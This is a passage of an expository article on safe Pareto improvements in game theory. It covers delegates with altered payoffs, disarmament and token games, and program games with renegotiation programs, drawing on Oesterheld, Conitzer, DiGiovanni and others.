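| What Alice and Bob would choose | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs under the new instructions |
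|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Alice demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the commissions would have gone to war, each country gains 4. Otherwise, each gets what it would have got anyway. The parliaments don't need to know which case applies. In the equilibrium where each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

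The false value of −3 is essential. If the parliaments banned armies but let the commissions use the true payoffs, demanding the desert would be each commission's best choice whatever the other did. Both would demand it, and each country would get 1. If Alice would otherwise have won the whole desert, Aliceland would be worse off by 1. As with the stronger bumpers in Chicken, making a clash safer makes both sides bolder. Under the new instructions, a clash is harmless to the countries, but the commissions try as hard to avoid one as they did before.

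The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives two similar examples. In one, the parties bargain as before, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and honour the result. In the other, an agent gives its successor an extra "surrogate" goal, so that anyone making threats will target that goal instead of something the agent originally cared about.

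### Safe improvements and corresponding outcomes

Let Γ be the original game, and let Π(Γ) be the outcome if the delegates play it. The players can replace it with a game Γˢ that has fewer actions and different payoffs for the delegates. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

u_i(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u_i(Π(Γ)) for every player i, with certainty.

Here u_i is the player's own payoff, not the one in the delegate's instructions. The improvement is strict if there is also some chance that a player gets more. Nobody knows either outcome in advance, but the inequality has to hold however the delegates play.

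Proving such an inequality requires knowing how play in one game relates to play in another. For each outcome of Γ, an outcome correspondence Φ lists the outcomes that the delegates might reach in a second game Γ′ if they reach that outcome in Γ. The correspondence holds if Π(Γ′) is always in the set Φ(Π(Γ)). If the list for an outcome is empty, the delegates never reach that outcome. Correspondences can be chained. In the Demand Game, one links the full game to its armed part, and another links the armed part to the unarmed game with the false payoff.

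Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if and only if some outcome correspondence holds that matches each outcome of Γ only with outcomes of Γˢ that are at least as good for every player. If such a correspondence holds, no player can do worse in Γˢ than in Γ. Conversely, if Γˢ is safe, one can match each outcome of Γ with all the outcomes of Γˢ that leave nobody worse off, and the actual outcome of Γˢ must be among them.

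The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but it clarifies what a claim of safety involves. The payoff tables alone can show that a change is safe only if some outcome is at least as good for everyone as every outcome of the original game. Otherwise, one also has to assume something about how the delegates think. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two such assumptions, which they defend by argument but don't test on people or software.

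### Can dominated actions be removed?

One assumption is that delegates never play a strictly dominated action, and that deleting such an action doesn't affect how they play the rest of the game. Game theorists rarely question this for one-shot games. It can fail if the delegates meet repeatedly or can make further commitments, because it may then be sensible to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

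It also fails for some real players. Some people in the experiments by Charness and colleagues cooperated even without promises, and GPT-4o sometimes contributed in the public-good game that Tewolde and colleagues used, although defecting was the dominant strategy in both.

Such behaviour would matter in the Demand Game. If Alice would have left Aliceland unarmed by default, Bobbesia would have got 5, but under the new instructions it can get at most 2. Bobbesia is therefore guaranteed to be no worse off only if Alice is certain to arm by default.

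A stronger version of the assumption would also delete weakly dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. But in some games, the order of deletion determines which single outcome remains, so the assumption would imply that the delegates are certain to choose each of two different outcomes. Deleting strictly dominated actions leads to the same game in any order.

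### Are games with the same structure played alike?

The other assumption concerns isomorphic games. Two games are isomorphic if one can be turned into the other by renaming actions and changing the scale and zero point of each player's payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates play two such games in corresponding ways if neither game contains a strictly dominated action.

Rock–Paper–Scissors is unchanged if Rock becomes Paper, Paper becomes Scissors and Scissors becomes Rock. If delegates had to respect every such matching of actions, a delegate who played Rock would also have to play Paper in the same game. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume only that play follows at least one of the possible matchings. It doesn't matter which, because they prove that if one matching between two games leaves nobody worse off, every matching does.

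The two assumptions are consistent because delegates could satisfy both by each following a book with one page for every possible game structure. Each delegate deletes the dominated actions, finds the page that matches what is left, and plays the action recommended there. Alice's book can differ from Bob's, so they might still go to war.

Real delegates may respond to more than payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often coordinate on whatever stands out, which can depend on the names of the options, and sending a leader has different associations from sending an army. Suppose Bob would have backed down from an army but stands up to an unarmed leader. Then (2,0) becomes (1,1), and Aliceland loses 1 compared with the default. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any relevant context should be part of the description of the game, so the assumption doesn't apply when context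 matters. This preserves the theorem but means it applies to fewer games. The damage in the Demand Game is at least limited, because if both countries would have armed, neither can lose more than 2 and there is no war.

The delegates must also accept the false payoff. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates have no aims of their own. A commission that cared about its country for its own sake would know that an unarmed clash was harmless, and would demand the desert more readily.

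Small changes to the game can also break the proof. Suppose Aliceland has a second kind of army that yields the same payoffs as the first if Bobbesia is armed. Aliceland now has three undominated actions but only two unarmed actions to match them with. The new instructions look as sensible as before, but proving them safe requires the further assumption that delegates treat duplicate actions as one.

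### Instructions that depend on each other

If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could arm and get 5. Each parliament therefore tells its delegate to play the unarmed game with the false payoff if the other country's delegate has the same instruction, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert.

A country that submits any other instruction faces an armed demand, and the most it can then get is 0, by arming and refraining. If both countries submit the conditional instruction, neither gets less than 0, whatever Alice and Bob choose. So neither can gain by changing only its own instruction, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this method can support any safe Pareto improvement if the default gives each player, on average, at least as much as the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to.

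The threat of war protects each country from being exploited. Suppose Aliceland instead told Alice to play the original game as well as possible if the two countries' instructions differed. Bobbesia could then order Bob to make an armed demand no matter what. Alice would see the order and refrain, and Bobbesia would get 2.

But the threat also hurts a country that only wants to keep the default. If Bobbesia tells Bob to play the original game, it faces an armed demand and gets at most 0, instead of the 0.75 it might have expected. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an alternative, a joint contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. If a country refuses to sign, everyone stays at the baseline, as with Fligler's losing contracts.

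### When only one player changes its instructions

Sometimes a change by one player is enough to make both better off. In the Temptation Game, Player 1 chooses whether to give in to a temptation, and Player 2 chooses whether to impose controls. Giving in is better for Player 1 whatever Player 2 does, so Player 2 imposes controls, and Player 1 gets 1 while Player 2 gets 2. If Player 1 orders a delegate to resist, Player 2's best reply is to lift the controls, and both get 4.

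The simpler version needs only an ordinary commitment, but a more complicated one also needs a false payoff. Two players each deploy a robot to work on Project 1 or Project 2. The robots do better if they choose the same project, but Player 1 prefers Project 1 and Player 2 prefers Project 2. The robots also share a resource. Player 1's robot has an incentive to steal it, and Player 2's robot can guard it, though guarding makes both worse off.

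By default, Player 1's robot steals and Player 2's robot guards. Player 1 then gets 4 if both robots work on Project 1, 2 if both work on Project 2, and 1 if they choose differently. If Player 1 forbids stealing, the guard becomes unnecessary, but Player 1's payoffs change unevenly, which might affect which project the robots choose. Player 1 therefore tells its robot to choose a project as if the payoffs were still 4, 2 and 1. Player 2's true payoffs rise by 1 in every case, so Player 2's incentives in choosing a project stay the same and its robot needs no new instructions.

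A player who can commit alone might prefer to order their robot to work on Project 1 and leave the other player to follow. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the other player may retaliate. They point to the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. In the standard theoretical solution the responder gets almost nothing, but in experiments people often settle on an equal split. A safe improvement gives the other player less reason to retaliate because it doesn't leave them worse off.

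### Finding a safe improvement

One way to search for a safe improvement is to delete all dominated actions, then try replacing each remaining action with some action of the original game so that no outcome becomes worse for anyone. In the Demand Game, each country has two remaining actions and four possible replacements. The two replacements must differ from each other, so each country has 12 ways to choose them, which gives 144 combinations. Only two combinations leave neither country worse off. One changes nothing, and the other replaces the armed actions with their unarmed counterparts.

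The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of actions left after deletion. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has a non-trivial safe improvement of this kind is NP-complete, even for two players. They show that any method for deciding this could also determine whether one network contains a copy of another, a problem known to be NP-complete. The problem is still manageable for large games that shrink to a few actions.

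The problem becomes much easier if the players can replace outcomes one at a time. Suppose Alice and Bob only announce what they would do, and the countries then carry out the outcome the countries have assigned to that pair of announcements. The countries could assign (1,1) to the case where both delegates announce a demand and leave the other outcomes unchanged. A strict safe improvement then exists whenever the delegates might reach an outcome that isn't Pareto-efficient, counting lotteries as possible outcomes. A linear program can check in polynomial time whether each outcome is Pareto-efficient.

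This method assumes that announcing an action leads to the same payoffs as taking it. That may not be true in Chicken, where drivers win their friends' admiration by taking a real risk.

A group that insists on safe improvements may have to give up a higher average payoff. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the delegates might reach (4,0) or (0,4), while a dominated action would give both players 3. If the delegates reach (4,0) and (0,4) each with probability 1/2, a player's expected payoff is 2. Always choosing (3,3) would raise this to 3, but a player who would have got 4 would lose 1. No strict safe improvement exists, because neither (4,0) nor (0,4) can be improved for one player without hurting the other.

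### Choosing a game for other people

The same reasoning applies to anyone choosing which game others will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of three versions of Chicken. The first has an extra, dominated action, and deleting it produces the second. The third is the second with its actions renamed and every payoff x changed to 2x + 4.

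In the armed part of the Demand Game, doubling each payoff and adding 4 turns −3, 0, 1 and 2 into −2, 4, 6 and 8. Every outcome is now better for both players, so a friend of Alice and Bob should choose the third game over the first, even without knowing whether they will crash. This works because the change raises any payoff above −4, and all the original payoffs are above that. If a crash were worth −9, it would become −14, and the third game would no longer be safe.

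Oesterheld and Conitzer define a "safe improvement" for any ranking of outcomes, such as Player 1's preferences or an auction designer's profit, so the person choosing doesn't have to care about both players. They also allow any assumptions about how play in different games is related, which makes safe improvements harder to identify. Given a finite list of games and a consistent set of assumptions, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. To disprove a safe improvement, it is enough to describe a single pattern of play that fits every assumption and makes the proposed replacement turn out no better. Proving one requires ruling out every such pattern, and no known method does this efficiently in all cases.

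Some simple inference rules are fast. They chain two correspondences, reverse one, or combine two between the same pair of games by keeping only what both allow. But they can miss valid conclusions. Suppose four games each have three outcomes, numbered 1 to 3, and we assume that no two games end in outcomes with the same number. Any three of the games can satisfy this assumption, but all four cannot, so applying the rules to three games at a time never reveals the contradiction.

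Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the simple rules find every valid conclusion if the assumptions are "max-closed". This means that one can rank the outcomes within each game so that whenever x₁ can go with y₁ and x₂ can go with y₂, the higher-ranked of x₁ and x₂ can also go with the higher-ranked of y₁ and y₂. The assumptions about dominated actions and isomorphic games both qualify. So does the assumption that players choose a Nash equilibrium without randomizing whenever one exists, as well as an assumption about games like these two Stag Hunts:

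| | First game: Player 2 plays H | First game: Player 2 plays L | Second game: Player 2 plays H | Second game: Player 2 plays L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays H | 8, 8 | 0, 4 | 9, 8 | 1, 3 |
| Player 1 plays L | 4, 0 | 7, 7 | 4, 1 | 7, 7 |

Every change from the first game to the second makes H more attractive compared with L, so anyone who would play H in the first game would plausibly also play it in the second. This alone doesn't make the second game safe, because two players who would have settled on (7,7) might miscoordinate and get (1,3). If one also assumes that they play an equilibrium, they can only stay at (7,7) or move to (9,8), and the second game is a safe improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt the equilibrium assumption when a game has several equilibria.

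The result doesn't make it easy to find new instructions for delegates. The simple rules are fast when all the games are already listed, but the number of possible instructions can be exponentially large. The 2025 paper strengthens the earlier NP-completeness result, whose proof covered only safe improvements that certain rules could derive. The new theorem shows that, in this setting, those rules can derive every safe improvement.

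### Which safe improvement?

The Demand Game has only one non-trivial safe improvement, but many games have several, and the players may disagree about which to use. Suppose the countries can make another kind of unarmed demand, and a clash between two such demands gives Aliceland the whole desert. The countries could then safely replace war with this clash, for payoffs of (2,0), or with the clash between the original unarmed demands, for (1,1). Aliceland would prefer the first replacement and Bobbesia the second.

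In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two parties who could hold a lottery for a territory instead of fighting over it. One party accepts only a lottery whose odds match each side's chance of winning a war, while the other accepts only even odds. If neither gives way, they may still fight.

If Aliceland and Bobbesia each insist on a different safe improvement, conditional instructions can lead to a worse outcome than the default. Their instructions won't match, so both delegates must make armed demands. War is then certain, whereas by default it was only possible.

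Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept any safe improvement the others ask for, as long as it can't be safely improved further. Such a player still does at least as well as under the default. But this invites the others to ask for most of the gain, and if everyone is equally accommodating, they still need a rule for choosing. In a symmetric game, a symmetric improvement may be the obvious choice. Sometimes players can't tell which improvement they prefer. If one improvement mostly makes war less costly and another mostly makes the peaceful outcomes better, a player's preference between them depends on how likely war is, which the players can't say.

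The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this selection problem as one reason AI systems might not adopt safe improvements that would benefit them all. Another is that a party who expects conflict to be harmless may make larger demands. Macé and colleagues describe conditions under which players who do assign probabilities would each choose to take part.

### When groups deviate

The conditional instructions in the Demand Game are also a strong Nash equilibrium. Every outcome of the unarmed game has a total payoff of 2, and no outcome in the full table has a higher total. The countries therefore can't both gain by changing their instructions together, no matter how Alice and Bob would have played.

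Not every safe improvement is a strong equilibrium. If an unarmed clash gave each country 0 instead of 1, the new instructions would still be safe, because 0 is better than −3. But in the equilibrium where each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, each country would expect about 0.94. Both could get 1 by ordering their commissions to refrain, so the instructions wouldn't be a strong equilibrium.

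This comparison uses probabilities that the parliaments don't have. For them, ordering both commissions to refrain is risky, because a country that would have won the desert gets 1 instead of 2. Parliaments that insist on certainty would deviate together only to a further safe improvement. If they can use announcements, they can make such an improvement by assigning (1,1) to the outcome where both commissions demand and leaving the other outcomes unchanged.

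With three players, two can deviate together at the third's expense. Suppose three countries claim a desert worth 6. By default, their delegates would either settle for 2 each or fight a war that gives each −3, and nobody knows which. If all three disarm and share the desert equally, each is certain to get 2, so the agreement is safe. If any two countries can hold the third to 0, conditional instructions deter each country from arming alone. But two countries that instruct their delegates to act together can seize the desert and take 3 each.

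The third country can't prevent this, whatever its instructions are. Any two countries can take all 6, so the core is empty and changing the shares doesn't help either. It is also unclear whether the pair has violated the Pareto constraint, because the third country's payoff of 0 is worse than a settlement but better than a war, and nobody knows which it would otherwise have had.

Better instructions can help if one player can resist two others. The instructions in Oesterheld and Conitzer's general proof punish a single player who submits a different program, which is enough for Nash equilibrium. In a larger group, the instructions must also specify what happens when several players deviate. In Geffner and Tennenholtz's pirate game, each pirate could tell a delegate to cooperate if all the instructions match and to defect otherwise. This would deter pairs from deviating, just as a mediator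 does.

These arrangements also require players to see one another's real instructions before the delegates act. Aliceland could publish one contract but secretly offer Alice a different reward. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, keep the two assumptions about how people play but use weaker commitments, which the other players can check only by watching the game.

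## Promises that can be checked only after play

In the Demand Game, Bobbesia can see whether Alice raises an army, but not whether she treats an unarmed clash as if it were worth −3. Neither a court nor the fear of a bad reputation can enforce a promise if nobody can tell whether a player broke it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore ask which safe Pareto improvements remain possible if players can promise only things that others can check by watching the game. Players can make such promises about their own actions, so they don't need delegates.

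The baseline is still what would have happened without the promises, and the assumptions about dominated actions and games with the same structure still apply.

### Giving up an action

The simplest promise a player can make is not to take a certain action. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this disarmament. To check it, the other players only need to see what the player did.

Giving up an action can hurt the player who does it. If one suspect in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives up confessing, the other still does better by confessing, and the first suspect's payoff drops from 6 to 1. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game. If both suspects give up confessing, each gets 10, which is a safe improvement. But they have to do it together, because once one has given up confessing, the other has no reason to do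 the same.

Players can sometimes disarm in turn if they keep some means of punishment. Deng and Conitzer (2017), in *Disarmament Games*, add a "painful" action to a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 plays painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Player 1 plays painful | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

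By default, both players defect and get 1 each. Suppose Player 1 gives up the option to defect. If Player 2 keeps that option, Player 2 will use it, and Player 1's best reply is the painful action, which leaves both with 0.5. If Player 2 gives it up too, both do best by cooperating and get 3 each, so Player 2 follows. But if something interrupts the process when only Player 1 has given up the option, both end up with 0.5, half of what they get by default.

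The order in which players give up weapons can matter. *Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018) gives an example in which each player has two weapons. Using weapon x raises the user's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, while using weapon y only lowers the other player's by 2. By default both players use x, and each gets −1. If Player 1 scrapped both weapons first, Player 2 could keep x and get 1. Player 1 should instead scrap only x, wait for Player 2 to scrap both weapons, and then scrap y. If Player 2 refuses, Player 1 can use y without lowering its own payoff, and Player 2 gets at most −1 instead of the 0 it would get if both disarmed.

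Players in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma have no painful action to give up, but they can still disarm gradually by limiting how likely they are to defect. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 0, 4 and 1, as in the table. The players take turns halving their maximum probability of defecting, and after each cut there is a one-in-ten chance that the cuts end and they play the game. Since neither player knows which cut will be the last, both have a reason to continue. The player who starts expects about 2.4 and the other about 2.8, compared with 1 each without disarmament. But if the cuts end after the first one, the player who started expects only 0.5. For an idealized version that never ends, Deng and Conitzer prove that two players can reach any feasible pair of payoffs, or better, as long as each gets more than they could guarantee alone.

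Nobody can check such a limit from a single game, because a player who defects once may still have kept a promise to defect with at most 50% probability. Deng and Conitzer suggest relying on a reputation built up over many games, or limiting something visible instead, such as the share of resources a player puts to a particular use. Not disarming also remains an equilibrium.

These results assume that players reach a particular equilibrium, but a safe improvement has to work however they would have played. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, a lawyer (Player 1) negotiates a contract with a non-lawyer (Player 2). Each makes a low, medium or high demand, and the talks go badly if the combined demands are too high. Player 1 can also add loopholes, and Player 2 can insist on a simple contract to limit the damage. By default, Player 1 adds loopholes and Player 2 insists on a simple contract.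 The table shows how much each player gains or loses compared with that default if their demands stay the same.

| | Simple contract | Complicated contract |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes | 0, 0 | +2 to +4, 0 to −4 |
| No loopholes | −1, +1 | +1, +1 |

If Player 1 promises not to add loopholes and Player 2 then accepts a complicated contract, both are better off by 1 whatever they demand. But under the published payoffs, Player 2 does equally well with either type of contract when there are no loopholes, and may still insist on a simple one, which leaves Player 1 worse off by 1. The promise is safe if Player 2 does even slightly better with a complicated contract without loopholes than with a simple one.

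One can test whether a disarmament is safe by deleting the dominated actions from the original game and from the disarmed game, then comparing what remains. The disarmament is safe if the two remaining games have the same structure and no payoff has fallen, or if every outcome that remains after disarmament is at least as good for everyone as every default outcome. In either case, at least one possible outcome must also get better. The contract example meets the first condition once the payoffs are adjusted, and the Prisoner's Dilemma meets the second. In the Demand Game, a ban on armies alone meets neither, because it makes both countries bolder.

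Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that checking a proposed disarmament is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points, even if one player gives up a single action. No known method solves this problem in polynomial time, though most researchers believe it is easier than the NP-complete problems. Deciding whether a game has any safe disarmament is NP-complete, even when there are only two players and only one disarms.

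### Letting announcements decide

Players can also settle a dispute with a preliminary game in which they only make announcements. They promise beforehand to turn the result into real actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this a token game.

In one example, melting ice opens a sea passage between two countries. Each country claims either the whole passage or only the disputed part, by sending its navy or making a diplomatic announcement. If only one country claims the whole passage, international outrage leaves it with a payoff of −10 and the other country with 10. Claiming the disputed part by announcement is therefore better than claiming the whole passage, whatever the other country does. By default, both claim only the disputed part, and the game is a version of Chicken in which sending the navy is the daring move.

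The countries could share more if both claimed the whole passage. If one then sent its navy and the other made an announcement, the first would get 8 and the second −1. But each country may expect to get 5 by default, and no outcome or lottery gives both more than 3.5. They agree instead to write "navy" or "announcement" on pieces of paper, reveal them together, and act as follows:

| Papers | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | What the countries then do |
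|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 20%: both claim the disputed part by announcement. 80%: both claim the whole passage, and a fair coin decides which one sends its navy |
| Only country 1 "navy" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Both claim the whole passage. Country 1 sends its navy with probability 2/3, and otherwise country 2 does |
| Only country 2 "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | The same with the roles reversed |
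| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | A fair coin decides whether both claim the disputed part by announcement or both do so by navy |

Every payoff has moved 40% of the way towards 5, so the token game has the same structure as the default game. If the countries write down what they would otherwise have done, neither expects to be worse off, and each gains unless it would have got 5 anyway.

An observer needs to see the papers, the random draw and the countries' actions to check that both countries kept their promises. Each country must choose what to write before seeing the other's paper. They also need a single public draw, because if each country received its own secret instructions, observers generally couldn't tell whether it had followed them.

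The guarantee holds only on average. A country that would have got 5 by default still has an expected payoff of 5, but one time in three it gets −1. If the countries refuse lotteries, no safe token game exists in this dispute, because every outcome that is better than (5,0) for one country is worse for the other.

Even with lotteries, the Demand Game has no safe token game. By default the countries might reach (2,0) or (0,2), and no lottery improves on either for both countries. A safe token game must therefore leave payoffs of 0 and 2 unchanged. To preserve the game's structure, it must also change each country's payoffs by a straight-line formula, new payoff = *m* × old payoff + *b*. If this formula leaves two values unchanged, it leaves them all unchanged, so war still gives each country −3. Delegates with false payoffs could escape this restriction because they would treat a harmless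 clash as harmful, whereas the countries themselves know its true payoff.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld turn this argument into a test for two-player games with at least two possible default payoff pairs. If lotteries can improve on every default outcome, a safe token game exists. If there are two or more payoff pairs that lotteries can't improve on, no token game with the same structure is safe. If there is exactly one such pair, the answer depends on whether it is at the top or bottom of each player's range of default payoffs. A token game that always leads to the same lottery is also safe if that lottery is at least as good for everyone as every default outcome.

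For any number of players, a linear program can decide in polynomial time whether a safe token game with lotteries exists. Without lotteries, the known method takes polynomial time for any fixed number of players. Two payoffs determine a player's straight line, so the method only has to try every way of replacing a few payoffs and check whether the rest fit. If the payoff table is stored in a compressed form, the problem becomes NP-complete.

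The players may again disagree about which safe improvement to use. In the sea dispute, another safe version adds 2 to all of country 1's payoffs and nothing to country 2's, and a third does the reverse.

### Acting on a revealed default

A player can also promise to base their action on what they would otherwise have done. Sauerberg and Oesterheld return to the game in which two robots each work on one of two projects, while Player 1's robot steals a shared resource and Player 2's robot guards it. Player 1 promises that its robot will work on the project it would have chosen anyway but won't steal, so Player 2 can stop guarding.

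| Projects the robots would have chosen | Default payoffs | Payoffs with the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Both Project 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1's robot Project 1, Player 2's robot Project 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Player 1's robot Project 2, Player 2's robot Project 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Both Project 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

Player 2 gains 1 in every case, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that Player 2 therefore chooses the same project as before. Player 1 always gains at least 1.

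Others can see that the robot didn't steal. But to check the rest of the promise, they need to know which project Player 1 would have chosen, which they usually can't see. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest cases where they might be able to, such as when everyone knows that a player intended to copy a public figure or follow the advice in a forthcoming paper.

If all players can reveal their defaults, they can replace bad outcomes one at a time, for example by sharing the desert whenever they would have gone to war. As with the delegates' announcements, a safe improvement then exists whenever the players might reach an outcome that isn't Pareto-efficient, and this condition is easy to check. If only one player can reveal a default, deciding whether a safe improvement exists is NP-hard, even with two players, because it requires predicting how the other player will respond.

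The players must also form their defaults without considering the promise. If Alice only reports what she would have done, and knows that the promise will turn a war into an equal share, she should always report a demand. The countries are then playing a token game, and no token game for the Demand Game is safe.

A player might also bargain harder from the start because the promise makes conflict less damaging. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* discusses a party that demands 60% of a resource whether or not its counterpart joins the arrangement, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. An observer who sees the 60% demand can't tell whether the prospect of an agreement raised it.

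### What deters a breach

Keeping these promises often means giving up a higher payoff. In the sea dispute, suppose the draw assigns country 1 to send its navy and country 2 to make an announcement, with both claiming the whole passage. Country 2 gets −1 if it complies. If it claims only the disputed part, it gets 10 and country 1 gets −10. Country 2 gains 11 by breaking its promise, which is the largest gain from any breach in the token game, so a penalty must exceed 11 to deter every breach by one country.

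The lawyer gains between 1 and 3 by adding loopholes after promising not to. If Player 2 has accepted a complicated contract, they may then end up as much as 4 below the default. Sauerberg and Oesterheld imagine that the lawyer makes the promise in front of friends, whose disapproval would outweigh the gain from the loopholes. This works only if somebody can recognize a loophole, and Player 2 may need to hire another lawyer to do so.

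Sauerberg and Oesterheld generally assume that courts or the fear of a bad reputation will enforce the promises, and they don't model either. A court can enforce these promises more easily than a promise to contribute secretly to a common pot, because each player's action shows who broke the promise. Reputation can replace a court only if the player expects later dealings with people who will hear about the breach, and if those dealings are worth more than the gain from breaking the promise. Neither condition is certain to hold when two countries divide a sea passage once and for all.

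A penalty also works only if the players don't agree to waive it. If both countries write "navy", the coin toss may require them to fight, which gives each a payoff of −10. Both would prefer to toss another coin between (8,−1) and (−1,8), which is worth 3.5 to each. But if they expect to do this, writing "navy" when the other country also writes it is worth 2.75 instead of −4, and "navy" becomes the better choice whatever the other country writes. Both then write it and expect 2.75, so a country that would have got 5 by default is worse off. The token game is therefore safe only if the countries would fight when the coin toss requires it, even though both would rather not.

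## Programs that read each other and renegotiate

Each country in the sea dispute has to trust the other until both have acted. In a program game, the players instead submit computer programs, all at the same time. Each program takes the other programs as input and returns an action in the original game, so it can check what the others will do before it chooses.

The economist R. Preston McAfee described the standard example in 1984. Each suspect in the Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both submit this program, each gets 10. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects. The pair of programs is a strong Nash equilibrium for the same reasons that delegating to a mediator is. Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), proving that programs can sustain in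 a single round the payoffs that the folk theorem shows are possible when a game is repeated endlessly.

Comparing code is fragile because two programs that behave alike but differ by one space are not identical, so the suspects have to agree on the exact text in advance. Agreeing is easy enough when both want the same outcome, but they often want different ones.

### When players want different outcomes

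In Chicken, the drivers get 3 each if both swerve and −9 each if they crash. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. A driver can write a program that plays its part in any one of the three efficient outcomes if the other driver's program matches, and dares if it doesn't. If each driver picks the version that favours them, the programs don't match, so both dare and the cars crash.

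DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) analyse failures of this kind in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Each player in their model has beliefs, possibly wrong, about which programs the others will submit, and chooses the program with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. The result is a subjective equilibrium, which need not be a Nash equilibrium.

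Suppose driver 1 thinks there is an 80% chance that driver 2 will submit a program that swerves against "always dare" and dares against everything else, and a 20% chance that driver 2 will submit "always dare". If driver 1 submits "always dare", the expected payoff is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 9 = 2.2. Against any other program, driver 2 dares in both cases, so driver 1 gets at most 1. Driver 1 therefore submits "always dare". If driver 2 has the same beliefs about driver 1, driver 2 also submits "always dare", and they crash.

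### How a renegotiation program works

DiGiovanni and colleagues' remedy is to add a second stage. A renegotiation program contains a default program, which is whatever the player would otherwise have submitted, and a rule for improving on bad outcomes. For each outcome of the original game, the rule names an outcome that is at least as good for everyone, and in at least one case it is better for somebody. The program then takes these steps:

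1. It checks whether every other player has also submitted a renegotiation program. If anyone hasn't, it runs its default program and stops.
2. It works out the default outcome, meaning what the default programs would do against one another.
3. It applies its own rule to the default outcome and compares the result with what the other programs' rules propose.
4. If all the proposals are the same, it plays its part in the proposed outcome. If they differ, it plays its part in the default outcome.

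Suppose both drivers' rules replace a crash outcome with one where both swerve, and leave every other outcome unchanged. The last column shows what happens if driver 2's rule instead replaces a crash with the outcome where only driver 2 dares.

| Default programs | Default payoffs | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | 3, 3 | −9, −9 |
| Only driver 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |
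| Only driver 2 dares | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

If everyone adopts the same rule, the change is a safe Pareto improvement, since the rule never lowers anyone's payoff. The baseline is the outcome of the default programs. Aliceland and Bobbesia needed assumptions about how their delegates would play a changed game, but a renegotiation program needs none because it can compute the default outcome directly. (The programs must all finish running, and DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that they do.)

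### Why a player would add renegotiation

A safe improvement helps only if players choose to use it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under one assumption about beliefs, a player never expects to lose by adding renegotiation to the program they would otherwise have submitted. If somebody else hasn't submitted a renegotiation program, the player's default program runs as before. If everyone has but the proposals differ, the default outcome stands. If the proposals match, the outcome is at least as good for everyone as the default. If players also prefer to renegotiate when their expected payoff is the same either way, everyone will do so.

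The first two cases require that nobody punishes renegotiation, meaning that when none takes place, the other programs respond to a renegotiation program exactly as they would to its default. DiGiovanni and colleagues think it implausible that players would do otherwise, since the two programs behave identically in that situation.

But programs that compare code do this. When driver 1 adds renegotiation to "always dare", the code changes. The program that driver 1 expected to swerve no longer recognizes "always dare", so it dares, and driver 1 gets −9 for certain instead of 2.2 on average. McAfee's program has the same problem, because a suspect who adds renegotiation to it no longer matches a suspect who hasn't. The assumption is more reasonable if programs respond to one another based on what each would do by default.

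The result also doesn't determine which rule a player will add. Driver 1 may want to replace the crash with (5,1) while driver 2 wants (1,5), in which case they still disagree over which outcome to choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer found the same selection problem with delegates.

### A fallback both players can accept

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting each program accept a set of outcomes. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome that is efficient within the overlap. Otherwise, the default outcome stands. The players must use the same selection rule, but they have little reason to disagree about it, because a player who dislikes a rule can adjust their own set to compensate.

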